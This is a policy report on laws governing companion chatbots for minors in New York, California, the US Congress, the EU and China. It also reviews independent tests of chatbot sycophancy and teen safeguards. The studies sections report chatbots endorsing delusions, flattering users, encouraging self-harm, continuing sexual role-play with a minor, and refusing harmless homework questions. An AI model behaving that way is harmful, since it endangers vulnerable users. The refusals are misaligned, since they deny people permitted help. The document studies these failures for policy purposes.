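New York passed its companion chatbot law in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued OpenAI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* places it with California's SB 243 among the first few such laws. Under the New York law, companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

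California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The bill, introduced in January, at first met opposition, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it gained support after Adam Raine's death. A leak of internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children also increased support for the bill.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator maintains a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide and self-harm content. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual material and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

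These duties change little about the product itself. A chatbot can follow them and still flatter people, remember what they confide and keep them talking. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to crisis resources, so a referral rule alone might have changed little in his case.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a definition that could include ChatGPT. New York's definition is less likely to cover a general assistant because it requires a system to remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters.

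### The vetoed bill and Adam's Law

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Adam Raine's parents were among those who had pressed Newsom to sign AB 1064, Kate Wolffe reported in the Sacramento Bee.

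The dispute was largely about those words. A language model can produce almost any sentence, so a company can arguably foresee a bad reply even if it expects only one in a million conversations. Newsom wrote in his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Supporters replied that it targeted only a short list of the worst behaviour. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed lobbying by technology companies and planned to try again in 2026.

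Common Sense Media first tried again by proposing a ballot measure with OpenAI. They halted it after child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Lawmakers used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119. In April a business coalition called that bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

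The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office, quotes Matthew and Maria Raine calling the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Adam's Law. A photograph with the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine at an event that day, holding a picture of her son.

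Adam's Law drops the "foreseeably capable" test. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that the law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of harmful behaviour, so one bad reply would not automatically break it. That change probably made the law easier for Newsom and OpenAI to accept. OpenAI said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation.

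The law covers all five of the features that the Raines blame in their lawsuit:

- **Memory:** off by default, although a company may leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls against weakening safeguards.
- **Sycophancy:** reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery.
- **Human-like empathy:** reasonable measures against claims to have feelings or a special understanding of the child.
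- **Prolonged conversations:** a default limit of one hour per session, and measures to stop the chatbot discouraging breaks.
- **Constant availability:** a default limit of two hours a day.

Only a parent can change the default settings. But the law named after Adam Raine does not require chatbots to end conversations about suicide, the change his family most wanted OpenAI to make to ChatGPT. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. CalMatters described this as a duty to alert parents, but a company can often choose the crisis line instead, which is closer to OpenAI's approach than to the parents'.

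Legislators also struggled to define sycophancy. AB 1064 covered chatbots that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or a child's safety. Industry groups objected that nobody can say what is accurate on many topics, and gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa Claus. The July 2026 version of SB 1119 covered validation that served to keep users engaged and was likely to impair their autonomy. The final law refers to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". That is easier to recognise but narrower, because it leaves out a chatbot that agrees with a teenager's delusion without praise or flattery.

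Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that carelessly failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children could owe $50 million even if no child came to harm, but families who sue must show that a violation caused actual harm. A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, so families would depend less on what they happen to find on a child's phone.

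Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could exclude many small companion apps. The July version had required yearly audits and let qualified researchers study anonymised results. Lawmakers dropped both provisions, and the public will see only high-level summaries.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors six months before most of its new duties begin. It gives no later date for the deletion, so by California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. During those six months, SB 243's crisis protocol will still apply to everyone, but its break reminders and limits on sexual material for minors will not.

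Newsom signed 12 other child-safety bills the same day. One imposes a four-year ban on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S 9051 during her re-election campaign, saying there were "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). The law mostly regulates how a chatbot behaves in ordinary conversation, although her statement sounds like an accusation of failure to act.

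*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) lists the signed bill as S9051B in the Senate and A10379C in the Assembly. Legislators had amended the Senate version twice and the Assembly version three times, since New York adds a letter to a bill's number with each amendment. Hochul signed the version that the Assembly had passed 137 to 0 and the Senate 60 to 0 in June.

New York's law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that these include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and building emotional dependency. A company that removes the features can still offer the chatbot, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots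 for Kids* (2026) described the bill as a ban on the whole product category. Some companion apps would have little left to sell without emotional dependency, so the law may work as a ban for them but as a design standard for ChatGPT.

The attorney general can seek penalties, and a court could order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data. The state will run a public website for complaints.

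### The bills in Congress

The GUARD Act comes closer to a complete ban. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, a month after Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office.

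The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human or a licensed professional. It would also criminalise offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or urges them towards self-harm or violence. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* gives a maximum fine of $100,000 per violation, while Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, gives $250,000 per offence.

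A ban on companion chatbots might not have protected Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for homework. That would depend largely on whether a general chatbot counts as a companion once someone confides in it.

Nhando compares the GUARD Act with the CHATBOT Act, a rival bill that would let teenagers keep using chatbots with a parent's consent. Neither bill would require a company to act when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, such as by notifying a parent or ending the session. They also wouldn't make companies test a chatbot for child safety before release, which Adam's Law will require.

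The House of Representatives passed a much weaker measure, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Its supporters say states could still adopt stronger rules, but 44 attorneys general warned that it might limit their power to enforce them. A Senate committee then advanced four rival bills, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

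The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, follows the defective-product frame and would cover adults as well as children. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over unsafe design or missing warnings. That would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which the families suing in California still have to argue, but families would still have to prove that the product caused the harm.

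None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

California's AB 316 stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or blame the user. The law is part of the package described in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025).

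### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. Damage includes death and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed psychotic episode could qualify, but loneliness or distress without a diagnosis probably would not.

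The directive also makes causation easier to prove. If a family plausibly claims that a chatbot's sycophancy made a man's delusions worse, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect.

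That last presumption is easier to apply to brakes than to chatbots, because crashes are a typical result of brake failure, while researchers have not established that psychosis is a typical result of sycophancy. The family may do better with the rule for cases where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under that rule, the family only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

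Under the directive, a third party's contribution to a harm does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. Tesla owed only a third of the compensation after the Key Largo crash. Under the EU rule, a liable maker would owe the victims all of it, although it could try to recover some from the driver. However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm. National courts will have to decide whether a suicide counts as fault, but an existing illness is hard to describe as fault.

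Companies may argue that a chatbot's reply is information and not part of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The new directive also excludes information as such. Families would therefore need to blame the AI system that produced the reply, much as Megan Garcia had to blame the design of Character.AI's app.

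The directive doesn't apply to deaths that have already happened, because it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update to an existing chatbot could bring it under the directive.

### Questions, warnings and a Chinese alternative

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer but did not have to change their products. A similar study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024.

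On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They called these outputs "dark patterns", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. States already use consumer-protection law against dark patterns, which are designs that undermine people's choices. The attorneys general described the danger largely in the words OpenAI had used about its faulty GPT-4o update.

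The letter had no legal force, but in it the attorneys general asked for more than most statutes require. They wanted companies to train the people who rate models' replies to deal with sycophancy, to test for it before release, and to recall a chatbot if they could not stop dangerous outputs. They took the idea of a recall from product safety, and a recall would protect adults as well as children.

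China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that December, and these also covered adults. Companies would have to look for signs of emotional dependence and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly stated an intention to die by suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules would also bar companies from designing services to replace social interaction or encourage addiction.

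This approach combines the amplifier and failure-to-act frames and would go further during a crisis than any of the American laws. But it would also require close monitoring of private conversations, and the same draft banned content that the state considers a threat to national security.

### Arguments over age checks

A rule for minors works only if a company knows which users are minors. SB 243's special duties apply when an operator knows a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to ask. The CHATBOT Act would have a similar weakness because it does not require age verification. Nhando points out that a child who gives a false age would largely fall outside it. The GUARD Act would require companies to use a more reliable method than a stated birth date, such as government identification.

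Privacy groups object that protecting some users would require everyone to prove their age. The Record says that people might have to supply identification, biometric data or financial data every time they talk to an AI companion. Supporters reply that the harm is serious enough to justify age checks, and that users can too easily enter a false birth date.

New York tries to make age checks less intrusive. LaCasse reports that companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not use government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. The Character.AI bankruptcy is a good argument for deletion, since a company that keeps identity documents alongside intimate chats might one day have to sell its assets.

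Adam's Law relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device or app store, so a chatbot company would not usually need to see a document proving age. The signal may be wrong if the recorded age is wrong or if a child borrows an adult's phone. A company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the child protections, but few are likely to do so, because adults would then face the two-hour limit too unless the company actually knew they were adults.

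Better age checks would not have solved every problem in the lawsuits. Nhando says the lack of a reliable way to identify children was common to every case, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. If so, a duty to act on what the company already knew could have covered him without an identity check.

### Speech and lost support

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the threat of large fines under the GUARD Act would make companies overcautious: "They'll restrict access, limit features, or block minors entirely." The bill defines a chatbot as any system whose answers are not "fully predetermined", and critics fear that companies would cut teenagers off from homework help and search engines. Supporters of New York's law say it targets companion design, not every chatbot.

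American courts would probably accept a rule requiring chatbots to say they are not human more readily than a ban on flattery, because the ban restricts what a chatbot may write. The Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornographic websites but struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A companion chatbot isn't clearly similar to either, and the judge in Garcia's case left open whether its output is speech.

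A ban could also take away support that some teenagers value. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) links the popularity of companion chatbots to loneliness. The Assembly committee cites research in which users valued them for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment. It also reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% do so daily. Teenagers with nobody else to talk to may lose more from a ban than those with supportive friends.

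Supporters reply that this dependence is part of the danger, because an isolated teenager has the fewest people around to notice when a conversation goes wrong. Adam's Law is meant to keep some of the benefit by still allowing chatbots to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A company also does not have to alert a parent if that could put the child in serious danger. But the company has to judge that danger from the conversation, and a teenager who expects a parent to find out may stop confiding in the chatbot.

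### Why child deaths moved legislatures further

Under the new state laws, most of the chatbot behaviour that bereaved families blame in the original coordinated ChatGPT cases is restricted only when the user is a minor. Stronger evidence of harm to children does not explain this difference. Most of the medical research on chatbots and delusions concerns adults, and three of the five people whose deaths appear in those cases were adults.

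Part of the explanation is legal. American states have more freedom to restrict what companies offer to children than what adults choose for themselves. Parents can also control a child's settings, while it would be hard to justify giving anyone similar power over a lonely adult. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but he specified in it that the federal law he wanted should not override state protections for children.

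It is also harder to blame a death on misuse when the user was 16, and few politicians want to tell a grieving parent that the child broke the terms of service. Bereaved parents were persistent. The Raines lost the argument over AB 1064, then supported a compromise that passed almost unanimously. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits, the press and the Meta leak, and New York had acted before their son's case became public.

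Rules for children may also cost companies less. OpenAI could support Adam's Law and keep a warmer, more personal ChatGPT for adults, who make up most of its paying users. A ban on excessive flattery that also covered adults would affect its main product. From July 2027, a 17-year-old in California will have default time limits and some protection from flattery and simulated romance. At 18 they will lose these protections but keep the crisis referral and, if the chatbot's replies might suggest it is human, a notice that it is not.

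## Which safety changes lasted

The laws on companion chatbots are new, but some of the companies' safety measures date from 2023, and outside researchers have tested several of them. The table shows whether the main changes, as of early December 2026, met the three conditions for a durable safety improvement: they have lasted, they are hard to reverse, and independent evidence shows that they help.

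| Change | Frame that prevailed | Still in force? | Binding? | Independent evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's crisis notice (2023) | Amplifier | Unclear | No | Reporters could still get dangerous material |
| Replika's age checks in Italy (2023) | None of the five; the regulator relied on data protection law | Yes, when last checked in 2025 | Yes | Regulator found them deficient after two years |
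| Withdrawal of Tessa (2023) | Disputed: misuse or a faulty upgrade | No sign of a return | No | None on users' health |
| Character.AI's filters (2024) | Defective-product | Partly; an age limit followed | No | Testers logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours |
| Character.AI's age limit (November 2025) | Amplifier, with youth as the vulnerability | Yes, but the company is being sold | No | Journalists easily got round it; no study of harm |
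| GPT-4o rollback (April 2025) | Fault of tone, later amplifier | No; GPT-5 replaced the restored version that August | No | GPT-4o still often endorsed delusions in later tests |
| GPT-4o retirement (February 2026) | Low demand, according to OpenAI | Yes, in ChatGPT | No | Newer models reinforce delusions less; too recent to judge effect on harm |
| OpenAI's training on distress (from August 2025) | Amplifier | Yes | No | Better replies in several tests, though worse in long conversations |
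| OpenAI's parental controls (September 2025) and ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Amplifier | Yes | Not yet; Adam's Law requires similar settings from July 2027 | Alerts often failed; teen version too recent to judge |
| OpenAI's police-referral policy (April 2026) | Failure-to-act | Yes | No | Too recent to judge; no published error rate |
| New York's companion law (November 2025) and California's SB 243 (January 2026) | Amplifier | Yes, but California is replacing SB 243's duties towards minors | Yes | Too recent to judge; no compliance figures |
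| US car safety standards (from 1968) | Defective-product, allowing for driver error | Yes | Yes | About 552,000 lives saved by 2019, on the regulator's estimate; most outside studies also found a benefit |

Only the car standards clearly meet all three conditions. Of the chatbot changes, OpenAI's training on distress comes closest. It has lasted through several models, and outsiders have measured better replies, but OpenAI could alter it at any time. The New York and California laws are harder to undo, but nobody has yet shown that they changed how chatbots behave.

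### Retests of newer models

The best evidence of improvement comes from *DelusionEval*, a set of tests that Moore and colleagues based on real delusional conversations. GPT-5.4 endorsed fewer delusions than GPT-4o and encouraged or assisted harm in less than 1% of the relevant replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o. It discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

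Some of this progress only made up for earlier losses. Sycophancy rose to 35.5% of replies in GPT-4o, then fell to about 21% in GPT-5.4, roughly the same rate as in GPT-4 Turbo. Newer or larger models from other companies were not always better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave romantic or companion-like replies 27% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most such tests use developers' programming interface (API) to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) also tested the public ChatGPT website. An AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The study covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark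 per turn. The sample was small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, so API results can differ from what the public sees. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. A company could also undo this improvement without changing the name, so a good result in one month is weak evidence that a safeguard will last.

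Google's models seem to have had a temporary setback on sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 replies from three generations of Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most sycophantic. When the models had no special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in the second generation to 2.64 in version 2.5. It then fell, and the best third-generation model scored about the same as the best second-generation model. The pattern is tentative because Keough worked alone, used a Gemini model as the judge, and checked its scores with a panel of himself, three relatives and one other person. However, when a Chinese model rescored a sample, its scores largely matched the judge's.

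Conlon and Schwardmann found no improvement in everyday sycophancy across the industry. They sent the same 60 messages, each from a user leaning towards one decision, to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. This is compatible with the progress on delusions because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI seems to have made its models much less likely to endorse a delusion without making them generally less agreeable, which is the approach that follows from the amplifier frame.

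A general cut in flattery can also make chatbots too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made each of them more likely to respond too coldly to someone who needed warmth. GPT-6 Astra's rate of these failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. About half of the new failures were severe. A company that simply tells its chatbot to be more factual could therefore drive away some of the distressed people it wants to protect.

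All these tests measure chatbot replies rather than harm to people, which medical records could eventually help measure. Bergson and colleagues noted a high number of psychosis cases involving chatbots after GPT-4o's release, but their study design could not show that the model caused them. Their records end in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A later search could show whether cases then fell, although doctors are asking about chatbots more often, which might hide a decline.

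### Tests of teen accounts

Independent results for products aimed at teenagers are worse. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of risk using a child's ChatGPT account linked to a parent's email inbox. The parent received no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware, and only occasional ones about physical harm, pornography and health. OpenAI had promised alerts about acute distress, so the lack of malware alerts doesn't break that promise, but the irregular alerts about physical harm are more worrying. The current model gave fewer unsuitable answers than older ones, but it often refused harmless questions, such as anatomy homework, without telling parents. An AI model wrote the original prompts, and real children may write differently.

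OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections and less "friend"-like behaviour. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some got worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, so it would be valuable for a group with no stake in the law to repeat the tests. But missing alerts are easy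 to check, and OpenAI could publish its own alert records.

Adam's Law will rely on a signal that tells a chatbot company when a user is a minor. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much knowing this helps. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, an AI model played the teenager, and another model scored the replies of 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria. In half of the 32,555 conversations, the chatbot was also told that the user was 13 to 17 and given instructions, based on OpenAI's principles, on how to treat teenagers.

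The instructions cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. These rates are high partly because a chatbot failed a criterion if it went wrong in any version of a scenario. The effect varied greatly by type of failure:

- encouraging emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%
- crossing romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%
- failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%
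- failing to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%

Chatbots followed clear prohibitions much better than they recognised indirect requests for help. When the simulated teenager objected to a refusal, the chatbots' failures on mental health diagnosis also rose, by about 12 percentage points without the instructions and 10 with them.

Recognising danger was not enough to prevent failures either. Mock and colleagues read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots recorded before replying. When the reasoning identified a risk but did not plan every step the situation called for, the chatbot failed 58% of the time, only slightly less often than when it identified no risk (66%). When the reasoning planned every step, the chatbot failed 14% of the time. Better detection of distress, the usual remedy when AI is framed as an amplifier, may therefore achieve little unless companies also train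 models in what to do next.

Teenagers' accounts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) suggest that age limits on companion apps can fail to protect some minors and cut others off from support. One user told a chatbot they were underage, and it continued with sexual role-play. Another said an app had helped with their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". These accounts can't show how common either experience is.

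There is almost no evidence on whether companies are complying with the new laws. SB 243 requires them to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, but only from July 2027. The reports will cover companies' protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean better detection, more users in distress or more false alarms, so the state will still need outside tests.

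### What usually follows an AI incident

The changes in the table followed unusually famous cases, and most AI incidents lead to much less change. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents of all kinds recorded before December 2024. The responsible organisation made a public statement in 51% of them. Legal or policy reform followed in 7%, compensation in 6%, and the end of a product or feature in 4%. The data come mainly from public reports, so they miss unannounced repairs.

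Popchanovska and colleagues studied 9,705 entries from three incident databases and found denial in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the records they could classify. That figure almost certainly understates how often companies deny responsibility. Each entry relies on a single article, usually the first one linked to the incident, which may appear long before the company files its defence. The classification also counts legal defences as court action, so OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit would not count as denial. The study doesn't record whether responses worked, so it can't show whether companies that deny responsibility make fewer or worse repairs.

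If incidents threatened companies' profits, the companies' warnings to investors should reflect this. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the risks the companies involved disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Only 1% of incidents led to a revised disclosure that referred specifically to the incident.

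In a study of companies that file with the SEC, companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of wider social harms, such as damage to the news media. Investors want to know what might cost them money, and much of the harm from AI falls on other people. Companies may disclose the risk of chatbot harms more often than most. When Google's Gemini told a student to die in November 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. The study leaves out many start-ups because they don't file with the SEC.

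### Publicity as an informal regulator

Bad publicity can sometimes lead a company to make a product safer, as a regulator might. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI search feature, which suggested putting glue on pizza. Google changed the feature after the answer spread online.

They built a game-theory model of this process, in which creators choose whether to make a safe or an unsafe product. A safe product costs more to make, and creators earn money only if users adopt their product. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two news sources. The careful source costs something to follow and judges products correctly with probability *q*, which should be above one half. The careless source is free, but its advice is no better than a coin toss. Strategies with higher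 payoffs become more common over time.

Only the followers of the careful source treat safe and unsafe products differently. They adopt a safe product with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. From the model's payoffs, it follows that safety pays when:

share of users following the careful source × (2*q* − 1) × value of adoption > extra cost of safety

Suppose half of users follow the careful source, it is right 90% of the time, and adoption is worth 10 to the creator. The left side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, so a creator will make a safe product if the extra cost is 3. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the left side falls to 1 and the creator will make an unsafe one. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, safe development collapsed when reporting was too unreliable, or when careful reporting or safety cost too much.

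The payoffs also imply that once nearly every product is safe, users gain little by paying for careful reporting. If they stop following it, creators can profit from unsafe products again. This is a reason to expect safety changes won by publicity to fade unless something else sustains them.

In the model, the person who chooses a product also suffers if it is unsafe, and users avoid products they know to be dangerous. This fits the April 2025 rollback quite well, because ordinary users could see the flattery and disliked it. But the children killed at Tumbler Ridge had not chosen to use ChatGPT, and many of GPT-4o's most devoted users campaigned to keep it. Products in the model are also either safe or unsafe, although the same chatbot may comfort one person and endanger another.

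Publicity may work better when a law requires it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### Framing and its rivals

Framing may explain the safety changes, but so may publicity and other factors. If framing mattered most, companies and lawmakers should have responded differently to similar facts when the prevailing description changed. Some comparisons are informative, although there are too few cases to test this statistically and a new frame often appeared alongside press coverage, a lawsuit and a sympathetic victim.

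Lawyers for the families describe the same ChatGPT features as defects whether the user was an adult or a teenager, but legislators restricted most of those features only for minors. The victims' ages explain this difference better than the framing, which was the same for both groups.

Engineering ease and commercial plans explain the history of GPT-4o at least as well as any framing of the harms does. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days because it had an earlier version ready. It restored GPT-4o within a day that August, after customers protested its removal, and retired the model once few people still used it. Safety concerns may have contributed to the retirement, but they had not stopped OpenAI from restoring the model the previous summer.

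Companies do not always gain commercially from flattery, however. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. The conversations lasted about three minutes, so the result is weak evidence about people who become attached over months, but it suggests that a company can reduce flattery without losing most of its customers.

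Publicity and lawsuits seem to have mostly affected when companies made safety changes. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and it revised its policy on referring users to police two months after the press revealed that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

Framing better explains which remedy a company chose. OpenAI offered a choice of personalities when it saw flattery as a fault of tone, and worked on detecting distress when it spoke of amplifying distress. After it was accused of failing to act, it changed when it would call the police. But the remedy a company prefers may also influence its framing. A company that wants to keep its chatbot warm for most customers has good reason to prefer a description in which only vulnerable people need protection.

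Car safety is the strongest evidence that framing mattered. Nader's argument about the second collision let lawmakers require safer cars without first settling whether drivers or vehicles caused crashes. But the scandal over General Motors' detectives also brought publicity just before Congress acted, so framing may not have been the only cause. Whether a change was binding depended mainly on who had the power to impose it. Italy's data protection authority could restrict Replika, while the reporters who tested Chai could only publish what they found.

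### Whether liability makes products safer

Financial pressure should be strongest when a company has to pay for the harm it causes, but economists and lawyers disagree about whether product liability improves safety. In a 2010 article in the Harvard Law Review, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that for widely sold products it often adds little. Makers already have reasons to be careful, because buyers avoid products they know to be dangerous and regulators set minimum standards. Many victims also have insurance. By their estimate, lawsuits generate roughly a dollar in legal costs for every dollar that victims receive. They reviewed research on private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no good evidence that liability had made any of them safer.

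Suppose a safety feature costs $30 million, and leaving it out would cost the company $25 million in lost customers and $10 million in fines. The company would add the feature even without the threat of lawsuits. But if customers can't see the danger and no regulator covers it, leaving the feature out might cost only $5 million. The company would then add it only if it also expected to pay large damages, say $40 million.

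Later research on aircraft supported the sceptics. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturer liability for small planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became about 14% less likely once a plane passed that age. They suggested that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to sue the maker. This resembles Peltzman's argument about drivers, but a family's right to sue is unlikely to make a suicidal teenager less careful.

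John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal that the evidence fell far short of supporting Polinsky and Shavell's broad conclusion. They also argued that liability does more than deter, because it lets injured people hold wrongdoers to account. Wendy Wagner, another law professor, had argued in 2007 that lawsuits can reveal information about risks that regulators struggle to obtain. If so, some of the pressure that Polinsky and Shavell credit to markets and regulators may begin with lawsuits.

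Their argument fit chatbots poorly in 2025, because few users could judge how ChatGPT would behave after months of conversation and almost no American rules dealt with the danger. Liability may also succeed where publicity has not. Snap kept its speed filter for four years after the Wisconsin crash and removed it only after an appeals court had let the families sue.

The record for chatbots is less encouraging so far. Character.AI's settlements with families are confidential, so they revealed little of the information that Wagner values, and they contain no public promise to keep the age limit. Meta's social media settlement would last much longer and include an independent auditor, but state governments negotiated it, relying partly on consumer-protection law. A private family usually has to choose between accepting money and spending years seeking a ruling that other companies would have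 to take seriously.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument will become stronger where regulation does. From July 2027, companies that violate Adam's Law will face penalties in California even if no child is harmed, so lawsuits over children's deaths there may add less pressure than they do now. Adults will have few comparable protections, and for them lawsuits may remain one of the few ways to make companies pay for unsafe designs.
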